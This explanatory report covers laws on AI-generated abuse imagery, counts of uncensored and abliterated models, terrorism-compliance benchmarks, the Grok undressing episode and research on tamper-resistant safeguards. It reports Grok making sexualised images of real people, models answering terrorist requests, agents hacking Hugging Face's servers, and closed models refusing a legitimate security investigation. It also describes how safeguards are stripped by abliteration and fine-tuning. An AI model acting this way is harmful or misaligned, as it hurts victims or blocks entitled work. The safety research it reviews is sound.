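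The best-known offenders are easy to find because they advertise, but they are harder to stop. UA.News reports that, according to the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban began. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators, and eleven other countries had only temporary ones. It is too early to judge the law from its first day, but services based outside the EU will be difficult to deal with even when every country has a regulator.

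### The UK offences and authorised testing

The EU's ban leads mainly to fines, whereas the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* provides for up to five years in prison. Under the Act, it is an offence to make or adapt a "thing" to create child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. A "thing" can be a program, a file or a service, so the offence covers adapters as well as websites.

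The Act became law in April 2026, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces, notes that only some of it took effect on 29 June. The offence on CSAM generators did not, and the official text still marked it as prospective in August. The offence matters because adapting a model to generate CSAM was not previously a crime in the UK, even though making, possessing or sharing the images was.

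The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. The Act does not explicitly exempt developers, so this assurance depends on the words "for use". A general image model may be able to produce CSAM, but nobody made it for that purpose. A person also has a defence to possessing or supplying a CSAM generator if they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, that the file was one.

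A separate offence under the same Act, in force since 29 June 2026, covers making, adapting or supplying a tool for creating intimate images of people. It does not cover mere possession, and the maximum sentence is three years in prison. A court asks whether a reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied the tool for that purpose. The defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent the tool's use without consent.

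There is no such defence for CSAM generators. The difference makes sense because CSAM generators have no lawful use, whereas consenting adults can lawfully use a tool for intimate images.

Under either offence, a site that stores files for its users does not commit a crime if it did not know what a file was and removed it promptly after finding out. Hosts therefore have a good reason to act on reports but less reason to search for illegal files themselves, since a site that never checks is less likely to learn of a file it must remove.

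UK developers who tested their models for CSAM also risked prosecution, as CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025) explains. In a policy paper on the bill, the UK government proposed letting ministers give authorised testers a defence. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (2025) extended the plan to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The final Act includes a testing defence, but no one can rely on it until ministers make regulations, and it does not require developers to test.

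### The US duty to remove published images

The US Take It Down Act, adopted in May 2025, covers publication instead of generation. It criminalises knowingly publishing intimate images of a real person without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms that carry users' posts have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) describes a 48-hour duty in the new UK Act as well.

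The duty works whichever model made the image, as OpenAI's CSAM classifier does, but only after someone has shared it. Someone, usually the victim, must also find the image, which is unlikely if it circulates in an encrypted chat. The duty requires nothing of the developer whose model produced the image.

### How far each rule reaches

| Target | Licences | EU ban | UK offences | US Take It Down Act |
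|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Apply if it uses someone else's licensed weights | Needs adequate safeguards | Apply if it supplies a tool made for abuse | Must remove reported images if it carries users' posts |
| Company running downloaded weights | Apply; FLUX terms require filters or review | Applies to services it offers and to deliberate misuse | Apply if it adapts or supplies a tool for abuse | Applies if it publishes the images |
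| Site distributing modified models | Restrictions should accompany each model | Falls mainly on the provider of the modified system | Exempt if unaware and quick to remove | Covers images on the site, not model files |
| Person with a private computer | Apply, but the licensor cannot see a breach | Does not cover purely personal use | Will cover making or possessing a CSAM generator | Applies if the person publishes |

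The rules are strongest against hosted services, which are also the easiest to investigate. A regulator or journalist can open an account and see what the service refuses. A company that runs model weights privately is harder to examine from outside, but its employees might report it, and its customers may notice if it has no filter.

The UK offence on CSAM generators will apply most broadly to private computers, because possessing the adapted model will be enough to commit it. Police would not need to prove that the owner had made an image with the model. They would still need a reason to search the computer, such as an upload that a platform reported or evidence from another offender's phone.

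The same Act lets border officers require a traveller to unlock a device for scanning if they reasonably suspect it contains CSAM. The scan takes about 15 seconds, but according to the government's factsheet, it finds only images already in a police database. It would miss a newly generated picture, and it doesn't look for models. If the traveller refuses to unlock the device and officers seize it, they could find both in the full forensic examination that follows.

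### Should developers have to build in safeguards?

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and gets it removed, wants AI products made safe before release. Its chief executive, Kerry Smith, says in Greenberg's *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that authorised testing could be "a vital step" towards this. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) announced the legal change alongside IWF figures showing a sharp rise in reports.

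The main argument for making such work compulsory is that before release the developer can clean the training data, test the model and decide whether to publish it, but afterwards it controls none of the copies. Regulators can enforce a duty on the developer because they know who it is. The duty would also put careful companies on a more equal footing with competitors that skip the testing. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects the EU ban to at least make large companies think harder about protective measures.

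Critics of such duties point out that they burden people who were not going to misuse anything. Stability AI argued for openness on the grounds that developers can freely use, integrate and adapt a published model. A university group with no lawyers or safety team may decide not to publish a small image model if it faces the same fines as a large company for what strangers do with the model. Meanwhile, a person who wants abusive images can remove the safeguards or use an older model.

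AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written before the EU agreed its final text, takes a position between these, arguing that providers who take appropriate precautions, and whose systems do not explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes, should not be liable when third parties misuse or jailbreak them. The final Regulation largely follows that approach, although its "reasonable and adequate" standard leaves small developers unsure how much precaution is enough. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the harms are real but criticises lawmakers for rushing the bans through and bypassing the AI Act's procedure for revising its list of prohibited practices.

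Safeguards prevent some abuse even though determined offenders will get round any of them, because many people who would type a request into an app will not retrain a model. Lawmakers wrote the laws without good evidence of how many people would retrain a model and how many would only use an app.

The objection about cost is harder to dismiss, partly because a developer in the EU has to show that its safeguards work against CSAM, but testing them directly may mean generating CSAM. The Regulation allows this kind of testing only where national law provides a defence, and the developer may be in a country that has none. Large companies can pay for legal advice or work with an authorised organisation. Other developers need a lawful and affordable way to test the safeguards they are required to build in, and Gaussian probing is one of the few methods that might provide it.

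Even a well-designed duty would apply mainly to future releases and leave the downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion as they are.

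## Observed circulation of modified models and abusive output

Nobody can count the models that people alter on their own computers, or the text and images those models produce. Researchers and hotlines can count only what turns up in public, such as an altered model uploaded to a hosting site or an abusive image that someone reports. These counts are decent evidence of how easy modified models are to get, but much weaker evidence of how often people use them for abuse.

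### Counting modified text models

Most counts of modified models come from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, which stores each upload in a folder called a repository. The peer-reviewed study *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched the site for repositories with terms such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay" in their names, tags or descriptions. After removing repeated names and models that don't generate text, it counted 8,608 repositories on 9 September 2025. Because the search depends on what uploaders write, it misses modified models that they describe in neutral terms. The term "roleplay" may also match models made for fantasy adventures that still refuse many requests.

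Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, tried to find uncensored models that keyword searches miss. They built a graph of 17,104 models and the datasets behind them, linking each model or dataset to any others it was derived from. They labelled 1,218 uncensored models and 171 datasets, then used a learning algorithm to spread the labels along the links. For example, the algorithm would probably label a model uncensored if it was trained on a dataset of harmful answers, even if there was nothing about safeguards in its description.

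The algorithm labelled 11,598 models as uncensored. Lin and colleagues checked 84 of these, chosen at random, and all 84 were uncensored. The error rate among the labelled models could still be as high as about 3.5%, and the check did not measure how many uncensored models the algorithm missed.

"Uncensored" here also includes models that never had safeguards. One of the 11,598 is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an unmodified release from the French company Mistral that people had downloaded more than 19 million times.

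NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) gives a narrower count of over 6,000 "abliterated" models listed on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration means editing a model's weights directly so that it stops refusing. NPR also cites a finding by NCITE, a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, that abliterated models now outnumber models altered in other ways.

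The largest figure comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online. It found more than 29,000 Hugging Face repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

| Count | Date | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,608 | September 2025 | Text-model repositories that match a list of search terms | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* |
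| 11,598 | Published 2025 | Models without safeguards, including some that never had any | Lin and colleagues |
| Over 6,000 | May 2026 | Models altered by abliteration | NPR |
| Over 29,000 | September 2026 | Repositories advertising models without safeguards | CBS News |

### Why the counts differ

Copies account for much of the confusion over how many modified models are in circulation. Suppose someone strips the safeguards from a model and uploads it to Hugging Face. A second person compresses it to four sizes, for computers with different amounts of memory, and uploads each one separately. A third merges it with another model and uploads the result. Together they have created six repositories, although only the first person removed any safeguards.

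This kind of repackaging is common. More than half of the models in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* were in a file format designed for consumer hardware. One account, apparently run by a single person, held 1,593 of the 8,608 repositories. The study removed repeated names from its list, but compressed versions of the same model have different names, so they remained.

The counts from September 2025 and September 2026 are not comparable enough to show that the number of modified models more than tripled. The earlier study left out image models and used its own list of search terms, and there is no reason to think that Tech Against Terrorism searched for the same terms. NPR's two figures are better evidence of growth because both cover the same method, abliteration. But abliteration was new in 2024, so the first figure was bound to be low, and some people who use it now would otherwise have removed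 the safeguards by retraining. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that growth had recently slowed, apparently because developers were releasing fewer notable new models to modify.

All of these numbers are small compared with Hugging Face as a whole. The 8,608 repositories were about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on the site at the time. But someone who wants a modified model needs only one, so availability stopped being an obstacle long before the count reached 29,000.

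### Downloads and apps

The repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* had 43.1 million recorded downloads, excluding 837 repositories for which Hugging Face gave no figure. That is only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Download counts don't show how many people obtained a model, because a rented server may download the same file every time it starts, and copies shared between friends aren't counted.

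Five accounts were responsible for 60.6% of the downloads, and twenty for 85.8%. Hugging Face could disrupt most of this traffic by closing a few accounts. The disruption probably wouldn't last, because other people already have the files and could upload them again. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other hosting platforms.

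Few companies offer to run modified models for customers. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found one uncensored model among the 529 available through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Uncensored models are more common in specialised apps. Lin and colleagues collected 188 AI apps from seven online directories and found that 52 ran on uncensored models. They found another 229 open-source apps on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 32 listings about such models on three underground forums.

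These apps mostly offer erotic role-play, storytelling and uncensored chat, and a few offer help with hacking. Lin and colleagues classify all of this as malicious, which is too broad, because adults in many countries can lawfully write erotic fiction with a chatbot. But they also found that some of the role-play involved the sexual abuse of children. The apps breached the licences of at least a quarter of the open-source models they used. This is some of the best available evidence that licence terms do little to restrain even businesses that advertise openly.

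### How much modification changes the answers

Researchers have tested whether some models labeled "uncensored" actually answer harmful requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 modified models and 5 originals on 50 prompts. The originals complied with 19.2% of the prompts on average, and the modified models with 80.0%. Smaller modified models sometimes complied as often as far larger ones.

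GPT-5 labelled each answer as compliant or not, and its labels matched a human's on 299 of 300 examples. The choice of prompts is a bigger limitation. They covered disinformation, stereotypes and breaches of Chinese or European rules as well as criminal instructions, so the 80.0% compliance rate is not specific to abusive content. The study also counted partial answers as compliance, and nonsense or a crashed program as refusal, so some of the remaining 20% may reflect broken output rather than actual refusals.

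Tech Against Terrorism tested more models, but only on terrorism. Its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark consists of 627 requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make. The second edition, from October 2026, covered 162 models and ranked 134, according to LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'*. Each model gets a score out of 100 for how consistently it refuses, with more weight on the most dangerous subjects. A model fails if it scores below 90 or gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

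The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that 81 of the ranked models gave a complete answer and another 51 gave useful advice. Only two passed, both provisionally, and both were Anthropic's. All 13 modified models failed.

The pass rate is hard to interpret because the rule is strict. If a model wrongly answered one request in a thousand, and the errors were independent, it would have a 47% chance of at least one wrong answer in 627 requests. A model can therefore fail while refusing almost every request. A strict rule is reasonable for this subject, but the score is a better guide to how well a model's safeguards work.

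Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's open-weight models, scored 97, and its abliterated version scored about 3. This is stronger evidence that modification lowers scores than the comparison of 20 modified models with 5 originals, because the two versions differ only in the changes made to the safeguards. The original's high score also means that its refusal training was working well. Open-weight and closed models scored similarly overall, so Meta had not simply neglected safety before releasing the weights.

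Unmodified models' answers depended heavily on what users said about themselves. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable answer in just under 2% of cases, compared with 16.9% for users who claimed to be safety researchers. According to LBC, 24 models gave a complete answer even to a self-declared terrorist. An abliterated model usually answers without persistence or a cover story from the user.

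Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) describes an earlier pilot that found the same pattern with almost 2,500 prompts and 27 models. Claiming to be a researcher raised compliance from 17% to 42%, and the two abliterated models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The October percentages are much lower, but the two editions used different questions and models, so this doesn't show that safeguards improved between July and October.

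Modified versions also appear quickly. Tech Against Terrorism found abliterated copies of popular open-weight models online less than three days after release, and copies of one Alibaba model within a day. Modified copies may therefore already be circulating when a developer discovers a problem in the first week.

### Evidence of terrorist use

The benchmark measures whether a model supplies what the user asked for, not whether the answer would work or whether anyone has tried it. Tech Against Terrorism found almost no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups use the modified models. The exception was a chatbot that a self-described National Socialist had made from an abliterated model and was selling for $14.88, a number with neo-Nazi associations.

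NPR also cites the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, which says someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. People in such chat rooms have reasons to exaggerate, and NPR does not confirm the claim.

Tech Against Terrorism also keeps a list of more than 30 public cases in which AI tools aided terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases are linked to more than 70 deaths. The list covers all kinds of AI tools, so it can't show how often modified models were involved. Some attackers may not need modified models, since the ordinary models in the benchmark sometimes answered too.

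The lack of evidence that terrorists are using these models is only mildly reassuring, because researchers would probably find out late, through a trial or a leaked chat. When someone plans an attack with a hosted chatbot, the company may have logs that investigators can request, but with a private copy, the evidence may exist only on a computer that police have not seized.

### What Hugging Face and Meta say

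When a modified model fails an independent test, Tech Against Terrorism wants hosting sites to keep it out of search and recommendations and to verify the identity of anyone who downloads it. It is not asking developers to stop releasing weights, but it wants them to test, before releasing a model, how easily someone could strip its safeguards. Researchers have begun to study that question in the laboratory.

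Yacine Jernite, head of machine learning and society at Hugging Face, told CBS News that the company moderates continuously and regularly acts against models that break its content policy. He welcomed the benchmark as one signal among many, but said some of the recommendations were incompatible with open research and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. He also argued against equating "abliterated" with "harmful", because a model that refuses harmful requests may also refuse useful ones.

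Jernite's example was Hugging Face's investigation after OpenAI's agents hacked its servers. Advanced closed models mistook the work for an attack and refused to help, so Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models instead. This is a good argument against excessive refusal and for having open-weight models available. It is a weaker defence of abliterated models, because it doesn't show that the investigators needed one.

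Modified models could have other legitimate uses, such as helping police simulate an attack or helping security researchers study criminals' methods. The developer of a program that automates abliteration told NPR that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, and that restricting modified models would leave those models to the powerful. The strength of that objection depends on the restriction. An identity check would still let a police force or a security company obtain the model, although it would deter some people with harmless reasons for wanting privacy.

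Meta replied that Llama 3.1 had undergone safety evaluations, including simulated attacks, and that its use policy prohibits harmful and illegal uses. Both points are fair, and the original model's score of 97 supports the first. But neither the evaluations nor the policy stops someone from downloading the weights and editing them, which lowered the score to 3.

### AI-made images of child sexual abuse

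The most useful counts of AI-made abuse images come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity whose analysts assess suspected CSAM. It found more of these images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the totals as 6,310 for the half-year and 4,512 for 2025.

The 40% increase in that headline compares the first half of 2026 with all of 2025. If the second half of 2026 matched the first, the year's total would be 2.8 times that of 2025. This projection is rough because analysts can find hundreds of images in one place and then very few for weeks.

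IWF's *AI CSAM REPORT 2026* (2026) gives a different total for 2025 of 8,029, which includes videos, while the 6,310 covers only still images. Comparing the two would suggest that the monthly average rose by a little over half, but for still images alone it nearly tripled.

The choice of unit can change the apparent trend just as much. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the 8,029 images and videos at 14% more than in 2024. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) covers the same year but uses the charity's count of reports containing such material, which rose from 193 to 491. One report can contain one picture or a whole collection. If both sets of figures cover the same material, the average report held about 36 images and videos in 2024 and about 16 in 2025, and AI-made material would have been turning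 up in many more places but in smaller amounts.

These figures count an image only if someone shares it, an analyst finds it or receives a report of it, and the analyst recognises it as AI-made, so they don't measure how much material people generate. The count can also rise because the IWF searches harder or because more people know where to report.

AI-generated images are becoming harder to recognize. Analysts used to look for an overly polished appearance, but IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that in 2025 they found this sign no longer applied. If some synthetic images now pass for photographs, analysts will miss more of them in their counts as image models improve.

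Reports from victims are another source of evidence. Report Remove, a British service that helps children get intimate images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed someone had altered their photos to look explicit, compared with 397 in all of 2025 (Digital Trends, 2026). These reports can include images that did not reach the IWF's analysts any other way, but only if the child knows the image exists and is willing to report it.

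### Which image models people use

A picture usually doesn't reveal which model made it, and the IWF's totals do not divide the images by model. The best evidence on this dates from December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory called an early version of Stable Diffusion the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, as CTV News' *Study shows AI image-generators being trained on explicit photos of children* reported. Later versions had made such images much harder to produce, but the early one was already built into other programs, and Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said it could not be taken back.

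The same study found more than 3,200 suspected abuse images in LAION's index of 5.8 billion online images, which developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. LAION withdrew the index, but the withdrawal could affect only models trained later.

The intended use of adapters is easier to identify, because many have descriptive names. After Civitai banned adapters that reproduce real people, users archived thousands of them on Hugging Face, a larger site. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found in July 2025 that many were explicitly for making sexual images of female celebrities, which Hugging Face's policy forbids. Hugging Face removed some, but not all, after Transformer sent it the links.

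### Grok and the limits its operator chose

The best-known case of AI-made intimate images involved Grok, an unmodified model. Its developer, xAI, ran it on its own servers and decided what it would block. In late December 2025, users of X began replying to photos of women with requests for Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok often generated the image and posted it publicly under the original photo.

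Outsiders could estimate the number of pictures because so many were public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. That category is much broader than illegal imagery, so the figure isn't comparable to the IWF's 6,310, each of which an analyst had assessed. Nobody could have made even a rough estimate for Stable Diffusion on private machines.

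In January 2026, X first allowed only paying subscribers to generate images in replies, which did more to identify users than to prevent abuse. It then said it had stopped Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Reuters reporters afterwards tested Grok with clothed photos of themselves and their colleagues. They still got sexualised images in most attempts, including some where they had told Grok that the person did not consent.

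Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and the European Commission opened investigations under their online safety laws.

xAI had all the control over inference that a private operator has, and for several weeks it used that control to permit the images.

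## Experiments on safeguards built into model weights

A developer that publishes weights gives up the control that xAI had over Grok, so any technical safeguard it wants to impose on private operators has to be built into the weights. Refusal training changes the weights, but anyone who has them can cheaply undo it.

Researchers have been looking for safeguards that survive further training by someone else. One approach is to train the model so that removing the safeguard takes far more work or ruins the model. Another is to keep certain material out of the training data, so the model never learns material that a safeguard would otherwise have to block.

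Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in training steps, each of which is one update of the weights computed from a small batch of examples. Removing a safeguard that lasts for 5,000 steps instead of 50 takes about a hundred times as much computing, which may put off a casual user but not a determined one. The model also has to remain useful. Overwriting all the weights with random numbers would give perfect tamper resistance, but it would also make the model useless.

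### How TAR trains against tampering

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the first method reported to make large language models strongly resistant to tampering. TAR simulates tampering during training and adjusts the model until the simulated tampering fails. It is not meant to stop someone who can spend a large fraction of what the model cost to train, because that person could train a model of their own without safeguards.

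Tamirisa and colleagues worked mainly on knowledge related to weapons, using Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They began by adding an ordinary safeguard, which did not have to be durable. It trained the model to produce random-looking activations whenever it processed text about the forbidden subject. They then repeated this procedure 750 times:

1. Start from the current weights and train them for 64 steps on the forbidden subject, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
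2. At several points during the attack, measure how well the safeguard is holding.
3. Calculate how to change the weights from before the attack so that the safeguard would have held better.
4. Calculate how to change them so that the model keeps its ordinary abilities.
5. Go back to the weights from before the attack and apply both changes. This completes one pass of the outer loop.

Computing step 3 exactly would require tracing how each original weight affects the whole attack, which is impractical for a model with 8 billion weights. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed amount added to the weights. It finds a change that would improve the tampered model and makes the same change to the original.

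The whole procedure tries to minimise this quantity:

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\, D_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\, D_{\text{retain}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights that the developer will publish, and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the same weights after tampering. $D_{\text{TR}}$ is text about the forbidden subject, and $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the safeguard still works on that text. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the simulated attacks. The second half of the formula concerns the untampered model and ordinary text, $D_{\text{retain}}$. The constants $\lambda$ weight the two halves. For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues gave the first half four times the weight of the second.

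The term for ordinary abilities has two parts, averaged over the ordinary text:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual training loss, which is high when the model predicts the next token badly. The other part penalises the model when its activations on ordinary text, $h_\theta(x)$, differ from those it had before the 750 rounds began, $h_{\theta_0}(x)$.

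The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ turned out to matter a great deal. An attacker trains the model to predict forbidden text well, so the obvious defence is to make those predictions as bad as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to resist only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They got better results by maximising the entropy of the predictions:

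$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. With four possible tokens, entropy is 1.39 if each has a probability of 25%, and about 0.17 if one has 97% and the others have 1% each. High entropy after an attack means the tampered model still picks tokens almost at random. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step.

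For safeguards that make a model refuse, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is instead low if the tampered model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

### What TAR achieved, and what it cost

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the weapons version with four-option multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge in three fields, so guessing gives 25%. They ran 24 to 26 different attacks on each model, most of them 500 steps long, and averaged the results.

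| Field | No safeguard | Best other method, after tampering | TAR, after tampering | General knowledge, before and after adding TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The simulated attacks made the safeguard durable. Without them, the initial safeguard worked just as well before tampering, but the biology score rose to 61.6% afterwards.

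TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer whose competitors publish models without it. A gentler setting lowered the biology model's general score only to 62.5%, but attackers then recovered more, reaching 39.9%.

Attacks that failed to recover the forbidden knowledge also tended to damage the model's other abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues regard this as a problem for the attacker, but a biologist who innocently trains the model on both permitted and forbidden material could cause the same damage. Training the model on economics worked normally and left the safeguard in place.

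The refusal version is more relevant to abusive content, but its results were much weaker. After tampering, an average of 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. The safeguard also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Few developers would accept that loss of quality for a safeguard that still fails most of the time.

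### What happened when others repeated the attacks

In December 2024, researchers at Princeton and Google released *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which re-evaluated TAR and RepNoise, two defences claimed to survive further training. They used the models, code and attack settings that the defences' developers had published. Their only change was to shuffle the training examples randomly, and they ran each attack five times.

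The TAR paper had reported that two of the three attacks later repeated failed completely and that the third partly succeeded, with a biology score of about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the repeated runs, but the highest score among the five runs of each attack was above 60%, close to that of the model without a safeguard. RepNoise had the same problem at two of the three settings tested.

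Average results understate the risk because an attacker can try again and keep the best result. If an attack works 30% of the time, someone who runs it five times has an 83% chance of at least one success.

Qi and colleagues also found problems with the tests. The first public version of TAR scored near 25% in the standard test, which compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. When they put the same questions in a chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the replies, the model scored above 45%. The developers' second version did not have this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. The TAR model also answered some harmful requests that the original Llama would have refused. Because a defence against one kind of misuse can weaken the defence against another, a developer worried about several kinds has to test for all of them.

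Both defences were supposed to remove harmful information. Qi and colleagues doubt that they did, because the models recovered much of the forbidden ability after training on material that did not contain that information.

They also objected to how the TAR paper averaged its results over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on the same method with the same data. The paper itself had reported that one technique largely defeated the safeguard, but that technique accounted for only two of the 28 attacks, so it barely affected the average.

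Tamirisa and colleagues originally claimed that TAR resisted attacks for up to 5,000 steps, but they have since corrected their paper. They found that a fault in widely used training software had caused their test attacks to present examples in orders already used in training. With the fault fixed, TAR resisted attacks consistently for 500 steps, but the results varied at 1,000.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make claims more like the ratings for burglar-resistant safes, one of which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can use that information, whereas "tamper-resistant" alone is too vague. They also want testers to design attacks for each defence, repeat them with different random orders, and report the worst case as well as the average.

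Both defences were weaker than claimed, which is common. Casper and colleagues found that papers often report defences that withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while in outside tests the best withstood several hundred.

### TamperBench and the search for the worst case

Testing every defence this thoroughly by hand would take a long time, so Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) automated much of the work in *TamperBench*. The team, from the University of Waterloo, the research non-profit FAR.AI and several other institutions, tested 21 open-weight language models: 16 ordinary releases and 5 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published defence added.

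The researchers applied nine tampering methods to each model. Two used harmless data, to imitate a company that accidentally weakens the safeguards while adapting a model for its own purposes. For each combination of model and method, a program tried 40 settings and kept the one that did the most damage.

Hossain and colleagues used two tests to measure the damage. StrongREJECT scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. MMLU-Pro measures knowledge and reasoning. They counted a result only if the tampered model lost no more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score, so a model that started at 50% had to score at least 45% after tampering.

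Without that limit, the search can find models that comply with any request but can do very little. For example, the MMLU-Pro score of the Qwen3-8B version with the highest StrongREJECT score had dropped from 59% to 18%. A threat written by such a model might be incoherent.

Even with the limit, all 21 models had worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. One kind of tampering brought a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

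TAR had the best worst-case result of the five published defences, lowering the score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that gap came from answers that weren't in the required format, but most came from wrong answers. Anyone who wants a capable model for abuse can tamper with the original Llama instead.

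A defence called CRL trains a model to process harmful requests differently from harmless ones. The model kept its general abilities, but CRL made almost no difference against deliberate tampering, with a worst-case score of 0.87. After training on harmless data, the defended model's average harmfulness was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. CRL could therefore help a business that wants to adapt a chatbot without making it more willing to write abuse.

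Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and applied each to three models. None resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 7% and 9%, and tampering still produced average harmfulness of at least 0.70.

Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, which used a short training run with only 2% harmful data. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings, Booster, which is designed to reduce the effect of harmful training steps, lowered the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. With the tuned defences, scores after a full-strength attack were still 0.82 or higher.

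So the defences can offer some protection against carelessness, but very little against an operator who wants to remove the safeguard. The scores cover harmful requests in general, and those for harassment or sexual content alone could be higher or lower.

Other researchers are extending the tests in 2026. *TamperTest* tracks a model's safety and abilities throughout an attack, not only before and after, which would help distinguish a safeguard that fails suddenly from one that weakens gradually. It combines the results into a single measure of resistance. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that testing resistance to further training is not enough, because people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights to bypass its safeguards.

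Better tests would matter for policy too. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers release advanced models openly only when credible evidence shows they can mitigate the risks. If a regulator had adopted that rule in 2024, a developer could have submitted TAR's original results as evidence, and the regulator could not easily have discovered that five repeat runs were enough to break TAR.

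### Leaving the knowledge out

Tampering with a model protected by TAR could bring back the forbidden knowledge because the model had already learned it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried removing the relevant text before training began. The team, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this on biology that could be relevant to weapons.

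The filter has two stages, so that most documents need only a quick check. The first stage looks for words on a list that a language model compiled from about 24,000 scientific papers on the subject. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of the listed words and go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the rest and discards those it classifies as being about the forbidden subject. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

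O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For the main phase of training, they chose to err on the side of removing too much, so they skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed words, which was 8.42% of the total. In a shorter final phase, they compared this approach with the full two-stage filter, which removed about half as many documents.

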